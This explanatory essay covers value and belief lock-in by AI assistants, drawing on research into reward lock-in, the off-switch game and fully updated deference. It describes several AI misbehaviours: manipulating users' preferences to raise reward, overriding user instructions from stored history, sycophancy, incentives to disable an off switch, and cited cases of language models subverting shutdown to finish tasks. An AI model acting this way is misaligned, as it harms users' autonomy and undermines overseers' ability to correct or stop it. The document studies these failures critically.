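# How AI systems can avoid locking in a person's values and beliefs when that person's objectives are uncertain

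## What it means for a person's values or beliefs to be locked in

AI assistants increasingly keep records of past conversations, which saves people from repeating themselves but also carries their old aims into new advice. Suppose a young lawyer tells her assistant that she wants to become a partner at her firm. The assistant stores this goal, drafts her emails with it in mind, and every Sunday proposes a week of work that serves it. Eighteen months later, she has begun to doubt that she wants partnership, but she has not told the assistant and probably could not yet put the doubt into words. The assistant therefore keeps planning her weeks around the original goal. She spends her evenings on the work it recommends and no longer sees two friends who left the law and could have told her what leaving was like. Her doubt is now less likely to develop into a considered change of mind, even though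 nobody has deceived or forced her.

Lock-in is the far end of this process, when a person's values or beliefs have become so fixed that good reasons or new evidence would no longer change them. The person loses reflective flexibility, the continuing ability to examine one's values and beliefs and revise them for reasons one can assess. The lawyer still has some of this flexibility, but less than she had before.

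### Wants and beliefs

Lock-in can be evaluative, affecting what a person wants, or epistemic, affecting what she believes. A person's evaluative trajectory is how her values, preferences and aims develop over time, and her epistemic trajectory is how her beliefs and her ways of forming them develop. In practice, each trajectory affects the other. The lawyer's wish for partnership determines which questions she asks, so she never tests her belief that she would be miserable in any other job, and that untested belief gives her a reason to keep wanting partnership.

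*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially would never want to see them. If they convinced him, he would always want to see them, even at times when he had stopped believing them. His new belief would thus make him want material that sustains it. If developers then trained the system on what the converted Bob wants, and he later drifted back to his old outlook by chance, the system would score highest by converting him again. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They add that measuring Bob's wants again at intervals may not undo it, because a locked-in Bob may ask to stay as he is.

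In *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, Ozzie Gooen suggests that AI could help people keep false beliefs indefinitely. He labels the piece speculative fiction, and it gives no evidence about how likely this outcome is.

Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, uses "lock-in" to describe the assistant's conduct rather than the user's values or beliefs. It occurs when an assistant lets its accumulated picture of a user override the user's current instruction without the user's permission. Yang had six language models talk for ten rounds with a simulated executive about a senior employee whom the executive had removed. The executive then asked for a letter or announcement that went against the direction of the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in 4 of 45 runs, and GPT-5.5 in all 45. Five of the models also received the same requests with no prior conversation and complied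 all 130 times, so the conversation history caused the failures to comply.

An assistant that overrides an instruction can shift what a person says they want, but that alone does not lock the person in. In a further experiment, Yang had 360 people decide to cancel an invented investment and ask a scripted assistant for the cancellation letter. Without warning, some received a letter that only suspended the investment. Afterwards, 70.0 per cent of this group said their own final intention was to suspend it, compared with 43.3 per cent of those who got the letter they had asked for. People gave these answers at the end of one short scenario. It is unknown how firmly they would have held the new intention, and Yang did not test memory carried across sessions.

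### Stability, influence, manipulation and commitment

Most people keep most of their values for decades, and this alone isn't evidence that those values are locked in. A man who hasn't eaten meat for forty years is locked in only if a good argument or a new fact could no longer change his mind. He may simply never have encountered one. Because lock-in depends on how a person would respond to such an argument or fact, even a long record of unchanged opinions can't show whether someone is locked in.

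Influence is much broader than lock-in. It covers any difference that an AI system makes to how a person's cognitive state develops, where the cognitive state is everything about the person that affects how they evaluate outcomes, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Carroll and colleagues define this difference relative to an inaction baseline, which is how the person would have developed had the system done nothing. Influence can weaken a belief as well as entrench it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite work by Costello and colleagues in which brief dialogues with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, also stress that influence on users need not be harmful or irreversible.

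Lock-in differs from manipulation, which is roughly influence that bypasses a person's judgement. Manipulation may have no lasting effect, as when a false countdown clock hurries a shopper into a purchase that she regrets the same evening. Lock-in can also happen without manipulation, as it did with the lawyer, who had asked for every plan she received, all of them honest. Lock-in differs from sycophancy too. Yang observes that a sycophantic model gives too much weight to what the user says now, whereas an assistant that keeps relying on its old record gives too much weight to who the user used to be. An assistant can have both faults, and its agreeable manner may then hide from the user how outdated its picture of them has become.

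Commitments are harder to separate from lock-in. Yang's collection of public reports includes one from a programmer who wanted to learn, and so told an assistant at the start of a project never to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete piece of code, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. The programmer had authorised that rule, unlike a rule that an assistant infers for itself. But authorisation does not settle every case. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who for health reasons asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it restricts what Alice can do tonight but not yet what she can think about her diet, and she may have had good reason to settle the question in advance. The commitment starts to become lock-in when it also weakens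 her ability to ask whether she still has reason to keep it.

### Degrees of lock-in, in one person and in many

Qiu and colleagues formally define lock-in as the "irreversible entrenchment of a belief". Irreversibility works better in a theorem than as a test for one person, since nobody can observe that she will never change her mind. For an individual, it is more useful to ask how likely she still is to revise a belief when there is good reason to. The measure has to include good reason because someone who adopts every new opinion she hears revises constantly, yet she lacks reflective flexibility just as a locked-in person does, since good reasons move her no more than bad ones.

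Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, offer a mathematical model in which the degree of lock-in appears as a delay. The model has three moving parts: the person's values, the assistant's stored picture of those values, and the values that would best suit the person's circumstances. At each step the person moves a fraction *w* of the way towards what the circumstances favour, and a fraction α of the way back towards the stored picture. The picture in turn moves a fraction λ of the way towards the person. If circumstances drift at a steady speed *v*, the person ends up trailing behind them by a constant distance:

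lag = (*v* / *w*) × (1 + α / λ)

With α and λ both at their default of 0.1, the lag is exactly double what it would be with no pull from the assistant, and if the picture updates ten times more slowly, it is eleven times as long. A sudden change gives a similar result. In simulations, the number of steps a population needed to regain 90 per cent of its earlier utility (the model's measure of how well people's values serve them) rose steeply where α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. If circumstances stop changing, however, the picture eventually catches up with the person and the pull disappears.

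These results come from equations and simulation, with no data from users. The model also judges people by what their surroundings reward, which is a poor measure of whether they have good reasons for their beliefs. A dissident in a bad society would count as maladapted, and the researchers grant that resistance may at times be a moral necessity. This objection does not undermine the narrower point that a strong pull towards an old picture, combined with slow updating of that picture, delays change even when the person is already moving.

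The older use of the term concerns civilisations. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill uses "value lock-in" to mean the fixing of a society's values for a very long time. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) describes two routes to it. Technology may perpetuate the values of one powerful group, or groups may get stuck in a bad arrangement despite attempts to leave it. Personal assistants could contribute to the second without anyone intending it. Tomašev and colleagues extend their model so that institutions follow the average values of the public. When assistants slow changes in people's values, institutions also change more slowly, which gives people less reason to change. The researchers call this "double stagnation". If institutions respond as fast as individuals learn, their formula implies that society changes half as fast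 as the outside pressure on it when assistants exert no pull, and a third as fast when α equals λ.

Many people can be locked in individually without their civilisation being locked in. If a million people were each fixed in a different outlook, the public would be rigid but still diverse, and their children might choose differently. Civilisational lock-in becomes a concern when something connects the individual cases, such as institutions that follow the average view or a single assistant that learns from and advises everyone. Qiu and colleagues model such an assistant for whole populations.

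### What a person really wants

An assistant could avoid much of this if it served the person's true objectives, or what the person really wants or would endorse. But "true objectives" can mean different things, as Alice's case shows. Her present preference is for fast food. Her informed preference is what she would choose if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well about them, which might also be fast food if her latest medical tests came back clear. The values she endorses on reflection are those she would stand by after examining her wants. These can differ from her informed preference, since she might know every fact about her arteries, still crave the burger, and wish that she didn't.

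Present preferences are the easiest to observe and the most affected by moods, lapses and the assistant's own recent actions. The other two candidates correct for this, but they require someone to estimate what a wiser Alice would say. Philosophers have set demanding standards for that wiser self, and Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", for example, had to be omniscient. Carroll and colleagues object that no real person can reach such a state, so no one can collect feedback from a person in it.

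Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, proposes a more modest version. A personalised adviser would model both the user as she is and the self she aspires to be, and would give advice that narrows the gap. The adviser must still use her aspirations from some particular date, and Lang calls the choice of date the Anchoring Problem. The adviser can "drop anchor" and preserve the values the user started with, or "chase the horizon" and follow whatever she aspires to at the moment.

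Uncertainty about objectives comes from four different sources, and what helps with one may be useless for another.

In the simplest case, the person knows what she wants and the system does not. Systems learn what people want largely from their behaviour and ratings, but behaviour is an unreliable guide. In an example that Carroll and colleagues mention, a naive learner that watches a weak chess player may conclude that the player is trying to lose. A system can reduce this kind of ignorance by observing more, using a better theory of human error or asking the person.

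Often the person does not know what she wants either. Lang notes that the self she aspires to may be sketchy, or romantic in ways that turn out to be contradictory. If so, the lawyer's answer when asked what she wants will be a guess, even if she sounds confident. She may need to try something else for a while before she can give a better answer.

People's objectives also change. Experiences can alter what they care about, some values become less appealing on closer examination, and others shift so gradually that people notice only when a conflict arises. Even a perfectly accurate record of what someone wanted last year can therefore be wrong this year. In practice, it is hard to tell a change from a lapse. Alice's order may show that she has changed her mind about health, or only that she had a bad day.

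Finally, there may be no settled fact about a person's values to discover. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that a person's values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them, and that a single score for each outcome would then misrepresent them. Lang draws on Ruth Chang's account of hard choices, in which neither option is better and the chooser makes one of them worth choosing by committing to it. If the lawyer's choice is of this kind, no amount of data about her contains the answer, but a confident prediction from her assistant could end up supplying one.

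### Reward functions, policies, horizons and updating

Researchers usually formalize these questions using a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much a person wants them. Carroll and colleagues tie this function to the person's cognitive state, so Alice may score the same dinner differently in January and June. Most training methods instead assume one fixed reward function.

A policy is a rule that specifies which action a system takes in each situation. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, so the reward function determines which behaviour counts as best.

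The planning horizon is the number of future steps included in that total. In Bob's case, the first conspiracy theory scores −100 points under his current scoring, and each later one scores +100 under his altered scoring. A system that scores each step by Bob's outlook at that step therefore gains from converting him if it plans three or more steps ahead.

Bayesian updating is a rule for revising beliefs. It starts with a probability for each possibility, then raises the probability of those that predicted the new evidence well and lowers the rest. A person can use it to revise beliefs about the world, and a system can use it to judge which of several reward functions is the person's. The results are wrong if either counts the same evidence twice.

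Qiu and colleagues base their account of lock-in on a person mistaking her own opinion, repeated back to her, for independent evidence. In their model, a belief is an estimate with a precision, a number that grows as evidence accumulates. Someone who trusts a second source and believes it is independent adds its precision to her own. Suppose the source is an AI assistant that learned its view entirely from her. When it repeats her opinion, she takes this as confirmation and doubles her precision, though she has learned nothing. Contrary evidence must then be twice as strong to move her as far. If the assistant adopts her new confidence and returns it in full, her precision doubles again. After five exchanges, it is thirty-two times what her evidence supports.

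## The view that an assistant should learn what a person wants and serve it

The lawyer's assistant went wrong because it treated one statement of her aims as settled. An obvious remedy is to build assistants that stay unsure what people want and keep learning about it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, bases a general approach to AI safety on this idea, and he makes the strongest case for an assistant whose whole job is to learn what a person wants and serve it.

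### Why a machine should be unsure

Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, criticises what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine an objective and it works out how to achieve it. This suits chess, where the aim is clear, but in other settings people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. A capable machine with a faulty objective will tend to resist correction, because being corrected would interfere with achieving that objective. Russell believes that social media feeds already do harm of this kind. Their algorithms typically maximise clicks, and he argues that they learn to change users so that their clicks become easier to predict. His source is a magazine article that he co-wrote, so the claim is better read as an argument about incentives than as a measurement.

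He proposes three principles instead. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. An assistant built this way would assign probabilities to the things the lawyer might want, rather than storing partnership as her goal, and would keep updating them in response to her behaviour. If she ignored the Sunday plan three weeks running, it would lower the probability that she wanted partnership.

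Russell argues that this uncertainty matters when the assistant can get further evidence about someone's objectives. If it can never learn more, a well-known result shows that it can replace all the possible reward functions with their average and behave exactly as before. Suppose the assistant puts a 60 per cent probability on the lawyer wanting partnership and 40 per cent on her wanting to leave. The average is a mild wish for partnership, and a system that worked from it would proceed without asking her, whereas a system that keeps the two possibilities separate has a reason to ask which is true.

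Russell and his colleagues formalise the idea as an assistance game. A person and a machine receive the same payoff, which is how well things turn out by the person's standards. In the basic version, only the person knows the payoff function. The machine starts with a probability distribution over possible functions and revises it by Bayesian updating as the two interact. Because the person can take the machine into account when she acts, she can also teach it. The lawyer might turn down a case she would otherwise accept, just to show the machine that she wants fewer cases.

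Russell adds that a machine in such a game will generally leave alone features of the world whose value it does not know. It would not know how much the lawyer valued her dinners with her two friends, so it would avoid planning weeks that left no time for them. If real assistants behaved this way, much of the pressure towards lock-in would disappear without anyone having to write a rule against it.

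### The off-switch calculation

The best-known result about deference comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which studies a small game where a machine has three options. It can act at once, bypassing human oversight; it can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off; or it can switch itself off. The action is worth *U* to the person, where *U* may be negative, and switching off is worth 0. The machine aims to maximise the person's payoff but does not know *U*.

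Suppose for now that the person always judges correctly. She allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, so proposing and waiting yields whichever is larger, *U* or 0. Before she answers, the expected value of waiting is the average of that quantity over everything the machine thinks *U* might be, written E[max(*U*, 0)]. Without her, the machine has to make one choice to cover all the possibilities. It can act, for an expected value of E[*U*], or do nothing, for 0. The gain from deferring is the difference:

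gain = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

The gain from letting the person decide can never be negative. The larger of *U* and 0 is always at least as great as either one, so its average is at least as great as the value of always acting or never acting. The gain is positive whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a theorem in decision theory that free information never has negative expected value, since the machine learns from the person's decision whether *U* is positive.

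Suppose the lawyer's assistant could commit her to a two-year project that would put her in line for partnership. The probability that she wants partnership is 0.6. The commitment is worth +10 to her if she does and −10 if she does not, so committing her without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the assistant asks first, she accepts if she wants partnership and refuses if she does not. Asking therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is 4 points higher.

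If the assistant learns more and the probability that she wants partnership rises to 0.95, acting is worth 9 and asking 9.5, so the gain from asking falls to 0.5. In this example the gain is always ten times the probability that the assistant's best guess is wrong. This calculation leaves out the lawyer's time. Subtracting even 1 point per question for her attention would mean that the assistant should stop asking once it was more than 90 per cent sure.

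### When people misjudge their own wants

So far the lawyer has always known her own mind. If she judges rightly only with probability *q*, the assistant that is 60 per cent sure gets this from asking:

0.6 × 10*q* − 0.4 × 10(1 − *q*) = 10*q* − 4

Acting is still worth 2, so asking is better only when *q* exceeds 0.6. For the assistant that is 95 per cent sure, *q* would have to exceed 0.95. With these symmetrical payoffs, the assistant should defer only if she is more likely to be right than its own best guess is. But both probabilities are the assistant's estimates, so if it overrates itself or underrates her, it will stop deferring too early.

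Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some people should not have the final say. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. An adult who is unsure about her career differs from a toddler, but the calculation has no term for that difference. Her decision counts only as information about her payoff. If making the decision herself matters to her apart from the result, somebody has to include that in *U*.

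They also study a more realistic person, who makes more mistakes when little is at stake. If the machine's estimate of *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring becomes:

gain = σ² × *r* − |μ| × Pr(overrule)

Here *r* is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the action as its value to her rises, and Pr(overrule) is the chance that she reverses what the machine would otherwise have done. Deference is worthwhile when the machine is very uncertain and her answers depend strongly on what is good for her. Someone who would give the same answer however good or bad the proposal was has an *r* of zero, and the machine gains nothing by consulting her. Good reasons no longer change a locked-in person's answers on the subject she is locked in about, so her *r* there is close to zero and the argument for deferring to her is at its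 weakest.

An assistant also has difficulty serving people who are still torn between options. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, rework the game so that the machine learns from choices the person reports. They prove that a fully rational person always keeps oversight, and that a person with limited rationality can keep it only if the machine explicitly represents its uncertainty about her utility. They then consider a person who must choose between options she cannot rank. She may answer differently on different days, and a machine that assumes she has a complete ranking will treat the reversals as poor judgement.

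The lawyer might choose partnership in March and teaching in May because neither is better for her. Her assistant would then lower its estimate of *q* and defer to her less, just when her choice is most open. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that such systems must drop the assumption that people can rank every pair of options.

Designers cannot solve these problems by making machines as unsure as possible. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied a machine's uncertainty, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty gave it a stronger incentive to wait but made it less useful to the person, and its usefulness fell more sharply when it had more actions to choose from. An assistant that considered all of the lawyer's possible aims equally likely could not draft a useful plan for her week.

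### When the system thinks it has finished learning

If a system defers to a person because it is uncertain what they want, it should defer less as it learns. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) recounts the dispute over it between Russell's group at Berkeley and MIRI, the research organisation associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

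MIRI grants that an uncertain system has a reason to let people correct it, since they know something about its objective that it does not, but argues that the system would do better to learn this by observing them. Once it has, it no longer needs their corrections. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. In their game, the person's decision is the machine's only source of information about the objective. If there were other sources, they write, the machine might have an incentive to disable its off switch, learn what it needed from them and then decide for itself.

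Alexander illustrates the worry with an AI that announces it will fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is unsure only about the colour. A career assistant could make the same mistake by asking which firm the lawyer wants to be a partner in without doubting that she wants to be a partner.

Defenders of Russell's approach reply that if the system has learned correctly, the person loses nothing when it stops deferring. Her corrections were useful because they gave the system information that it now has. It would overrule her only where she was mistaken about her own wants, as a good parent sometimes overrules a small child. Some add that the critics are asking for an impossible system, one that is rational and lets people correct it forever, yet never concludes that a correction is a mistake.

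This reply depends on the system having learned correctly, and a system that has learned wrongly may be just as confident. Suppose the assistant is 99 per cent sure that the lawyer wants partnership, and one evening she says that she wants to leave. According to its model of human error, someone who wants partnership says this on one such evening in ten, and someone who wants to leave on nine in ten. By Bayes' rule, its confidence drops only to about 92 per cent. If it treats a second and a third remark as independent evidence, its confidence falls to 55 per cent and then to 12, so with a sound model of error her remarks do correct it. But if the model attributes all such remarks to tiredness and treats them as equally likely whatever she wants, they will never change its confidence, however many she makes.

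The critics therefore seem right that uncertainty about objectives is not an independent safeguard, because the same learning that may have gone wrong also determines how uncertain the system remains. But their objection does not show that a machine with a fixed objective would be safer, and it does not weaken Russell's case when the system's uncertainty is well founded.

Another reply is to stop relying on a system's uncertainty to make it accept being switched off. Benavoli and colleagues suggest ranking an instruction to shut down above everything else the system values, so that no amount of progress on its task could outweigh it. Designers would have to build this in deliberately. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. But even a system that obeys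 every order to shut down can affect whether a person gives one.

### When the wants themselves change

The off-switch game treats *U* as a fixed fact that the machine can discover but not alter. Russell lists the "plasticity of human preferences" among the open problems for his approach. He asks how to decide for someone whose preferences change over time, and how to ensure that a system has no incentive to change those preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy.

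Carroll and colleagues built a model for these questions, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes repeated choice with a set of world states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a single reward function. The dynamic version adds the person's possible cognitive states, written θ, and gives each its own reward function, R<sub>θ</sub>. An action can now change the person as well as the world. To determine which policy is best, we first have to specify which θ's reward function to use at each step.

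Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already knows every reward function the person might come to have and how its own actions would bring each one about. Any problems that remain in their examples therefore cannot be caused by the system knowing too little about the person.

The simplest example from Carroll and colleagues is Bob, who wants to see conspiracy theories only once they have converted him. In his natural state, he scores inaction at 10 and conspiracy content at −100. In his influenced state, he scores inaction at −100 and the content at 100. Showing him the content puts or keeps him in the influenced state, and one step of inaction returns him to the natural one. No policy is best by both sets of scores, so Carroll and colleagues call the case normatively ambiguous.

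Designers have at least three options for which of Bob's outlooks to use when scoring each step. Real-time reward uses his outlook at that step, initial reward uses the outlook he started with, and final reward uses the one he ends with. The table gives the totals over three steps, with Bob starting in his natural state unless noted.

| Objective | Leave Bob alone | Show him the content at every step |
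|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | 30 | 100 |
| Initial reward | 30 | −300 |
| Initial reward, Bob already influenced | −300 | 300 |
| Final reward | 30 | 300 |

### Scoring each step as the person feels it

Real-time reward seems like the natural way to serve someone because it measures how he is doing at each moment by his own standards. But it favors leaving Bob alone only over one or two steps. Over one step, leaving him alone earns 10 and influencing him earns −100. Over two steps, the totals are 20 and 0. Over three, they are 30 and 100, and each further step widens the gap in favor of influence by 90.

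If Bob were much more averse to being influenced, this would only happen later. Even if he scored his first exposure at −10,000, influence would still score higher overall from the 113th step, which is less than four months for an assistant that sends one message a day. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple cases with two outlooks and an irreversible change. If the new outlook allows a higher long-run average score than any policy that leaves the person as he is, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do best by changing him, however large the one-time penalty for the change.

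Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to this objective. They usually count a click or other engagement as reward when it happens, based on the user's judgment at that moment. As Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, it is still an open empirical question whether commercial systems discover slow, harmful forms of influence.

A defender of real-time reward could accept the result, since if the scores are right, the converted Bob is better off. Carroll and colleagues answer that the sum only makes sense if 100 points from the influenced Bob can be compared on the same scale with −100 from the natural Bob. Nothing in the example guarantees this, and adjusting the scores can't guarantee it either. The natural Bob could object strongly enough to outweigh all the later rewards, but the influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, and so on without end.

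They also give an example in which maximizing real-time reward goes against what every version of the person wants. In the ordinary state, the person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. In the altered state, the scores are 25 and 20. The person prefers inaction in both states, yet over three steps, leaving them alone earns 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system therefore does best by keeping the person in the state where they give higher scores. A designer could defend this by judging the altered state happier and worth having, but the assistant would then be following the designer's judgment instead of serving what the person wants.

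### Serving the values a person started with

If the danger is that a system will change people so that they score higher, it seems sensible to ignore later scores and use the original ones. This works in Bob's case as long as he starts in his natural state. It also resembles a common way of building AI systems, in which developers learn a reward function from people and then train a system to maximise it.

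Carroll and colleagues apply the idea to a therapy chatbot. Developers learn the current preferences of a user called Charlie, then train the chatbot on simulated conversations to maximise long-term reward according to those preferences. If Charlie currently endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot is likely to encourage them, even if he would have come to question them later. The reward function may describe Charlie's initial preferences perfectly, but it also scores later conversations, including those in which he might have begun to doubt them. The objective therefore produces reward lock-in, and measuring his initial preferences more accurately would only lock them in more exactly.

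An AI system can also lock in a person's values by keeping the person from experiences that would change those values. Carroll and colleagues imagine a version of the cooperative cooking game Overcooked in which doing a task makes a player enjoy it more. One player cares only about the score and about delivering plates. On his way back from the far corner of the kitchen, he could easily pick up an onion and add it to a pot. This would raise the team's score, but it would also move his tastes halfway towards handling onions, and he might then play in a way that serves his original tastes less well. A robot partner that serves the original tastes therefore has a reason to stop him from adding the onion. Similarly, a career assistant that served the lawyer's first stated goal would have a reason not to mention a month's secondment at a school.

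This objective may not keep people close to where they began. Carroll and colleagues give an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry would not make him happy, but he is doing nothing about it. His assistant motivates him to pursue it, because that is the best action by his initial values. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and scores the life at −10 a step. The assistant keeps encouraging him because it still scores every step by his initial reward function.

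The assistant has not obviously wronged Derek. He said in advance that the work mattered more to him than happiness, and many people would rather have written the poems. Carroll and colleagues think it undesirable to lead someone into constant dissatisfaction for the sake of a goal he no longer has. Either way, the example refutes the claim that a system has no incentive to change a person's values if it ignores later changes to them. The action that best serves Derek's original values also destroys them, and this holds however severe his later dissatisfaction is.

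### Judging in retrospect

Final reward also has some appeal, because people often understand what they wanted only afterwards. But when the system can influence Bob, final reward is the worst of the three for him. Real-time reward at least deducted 100 points for the first exposure. Final reward removes that penalty, because by the end Bob no longer objects. Influencing him therefore scores higher even over a single step, by 100 to 10.

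The same thing can happen to Alice, who wanted help with eating healthily. An assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than continually encouraging her to eat well. She ends up content with her unhealthy diet and approves of what the assistant did. The earlier Alice would have been horrified, but the training objective doesn't count her opinion.

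Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people read answers and then say which they prefer. These ratings are retrospective, since the answer has already influenced the rater. A chatbot can score well by being right, but also by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or leaving out inconvenient information. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may help explain sycophancy, although their model only approximates actual training.

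### Why retraining and shorter planning do not cure it

Some researchers respond by changing the objective more drastically, for instance by tying it to what would have happened if the system had done nothing (the "inaction baseline"). A developer who wanted to keep one of these three objectives might try smaller changes.

The simplest approach is to measure the person's wants again and retrain. This helps Derek. If the system adopts his current reward function at every step, it still pushes him into poetry, but it leaves him alone once he dislikes that life. Retraining doesn't help Bob once he has been influenced, because he asks for more of the same at every new measurement. One step of inaction would return him to his natural state, but nothing he reports while influenced gives the system a reason to try it. Frequent retraining therefore helps only people who come to dislike what the system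 did to them.

Developers can also shorten the planning horizon. Some forms of influence take many steps, and a system that plans over fewer steps cannot learn them. Others remain possible but no longer gain more reward than they lose, as with natural Bob when the system optimizes real-time reward over only one or two steps. But if Bob is already influenced, even a one-step system will show him more of the content, because showing it immediately adds 100 to the reward and doing nothing subtracts 100. A short horizon also rules out good influence that takes many steps, such as teaching someone a difficult idea.

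Some harmful influence arises because a system optimizes over too short a horizon. Clickbait gets the next click but gradually teaches readers to distrust the system's recommendations. A system that optimizes only for the next click doesn't account for this lost trust, whereas one with a longer horizon does better by recommending proper news. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon may replace one harmful kind of influence with another, because it may let a system learn how to make people addicted, which no single recommendation can do.

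It can even be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by the viewing time it predicted for the rest of the session. Such a system makes only one choice at a time, but its prediction includes the effect of that choice on what the viewer watches next. Carroll and colleagues argue that a system like this will converge on the same behaviour as one that plans over the long term, if developers repeatedly deploy it and retrain it on the results, and if its predictions are accurate enough.

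## Why uncertainty about a person's objectives makes lock-in harder to avoid

The systems in Carroll and colleagues' examples have the scores Bob or Derek would give every outcome in every state of mind he could reach. A real assistant has only the lawyer's messages, her calendar and her reactions to its suggestions, and has to work out from these what she wants and whether she could still change her mind. This lack of information makes lock-in harder to notice and can also help cause it.

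### Contentment and lock-in can look the same

Suppose the lawyer accepts every Sunday plan, works long hours and never asks about other careers. She may have found the work she wants, or she may no longer be able to take seriously any reason to leave. An assistant that brings up other careers every month would be a nuisance if she is content, but one that never brings them up would help keep her locked in if she already is.

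Watching her for longer may not settle what she wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why formally. It models behaviour as the product of a person's reward function, which represents what she wants, and her "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases and lapses. Even if a system knew exactly what she would do in every situation, which is more than any assistant could learn from its logs, it could not determine her reward function from her behaviour alone, because for any reward function, some planner would produce the same behaviour.

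A person's behaviour alone does not reveal her objectives, because a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever she wants can be paired with any reward function. Her behaviour is even consistent with the opposite objectives. A lawyer who wants partnership and pursues it competently would act the same way as one who dreads partnership and pursues all her aims exactly backwards. Nobody would believe the second explanation, but the lawyer's behaviour alone does not rule it out.

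Scientists often handle this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. By this measure, competent pursuit and backwards pursuit are about equally simple, since two minus signs turn one into the other. Some absurd explanations are even simpler. In one, the person wants nothing and simply behaves as she does. In another, she wants at each moment exactly what she does at that moment. Both need little more than a description of her behaviour, whereas a sensible explanation must also specify how strong each of her biases is and where it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible, provided the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They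 argue informally that the sensible explanation is more complex, and label this claim a conjecture.

A designer might assume, without noticing, that people want whatever they do. An assistant that trusts behaviour completely relies on this assumption, which implies that nobody ever makes a mistake. If a lawyer spends her evenings at her desk, the assistant would conclude that she wants to be there, and it could never detect that she was locked in.

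Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that learning what people want is hopeless. In one of their examples, a poker player with a strong hand calls a very confident opponent. She may want his money and have worked out that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by losing, and think his confidence means he has the better cards. In practice we could find out by watching her on other occasions, such as when she knows what he holds. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we would already be relying on "normative assumptions", beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People share many of these assumptions, which helps explain why their judgements of one another often agree.

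Shared assumptions are much less helpful for avoiding lock-in. The lawyer's colleagues would all agree that she does not secretly hate being paid, but they might disagree about whether she has worked single-mindedly for eighteen months out of devotion or because she is in a rut.

The assistant could test whether she is locked in by giving her a good reason to reconsider, for instance by suggesting lunch with someone who left the law. If she reconsiders, she was not locked in, but if she doesn't, the assistant learns little. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that she is locked in, and expects such a lunch to leave a contented lawyer unmoved 80 per cent of the time and a locked-in one unmoved every time. If she is unmoved, the probability of lock-in rises only to 35 per cent. If five separate reasons all fail, it rises to 57 per cent. The 80 per cent figure is also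 a normative assumption, because it depends on how often good reasons ought to move a person who is thinking well.

### The same scores, opposite judgements

Even if a designer supplies all the necessary assumptions and the system learns exactly how a person would score everything in every state of mind, it may still be unable to tell whether a person whose views have settled is locked in.

Carroll and colleagues show this with Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. When tired, Diana gives a nudge the same low score that unconverted Bob gave the conspiracy theories. A nudge energises her, and she then gives nudges the same high score that converted Bob gave the theories, even for future times when she will be tired and won't want them. Her scores for being left alone also match Bob's. The two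 problems are mathematically identical, except that "tired" replaces "natural" and "nudge" replaces "conspiracy theory".

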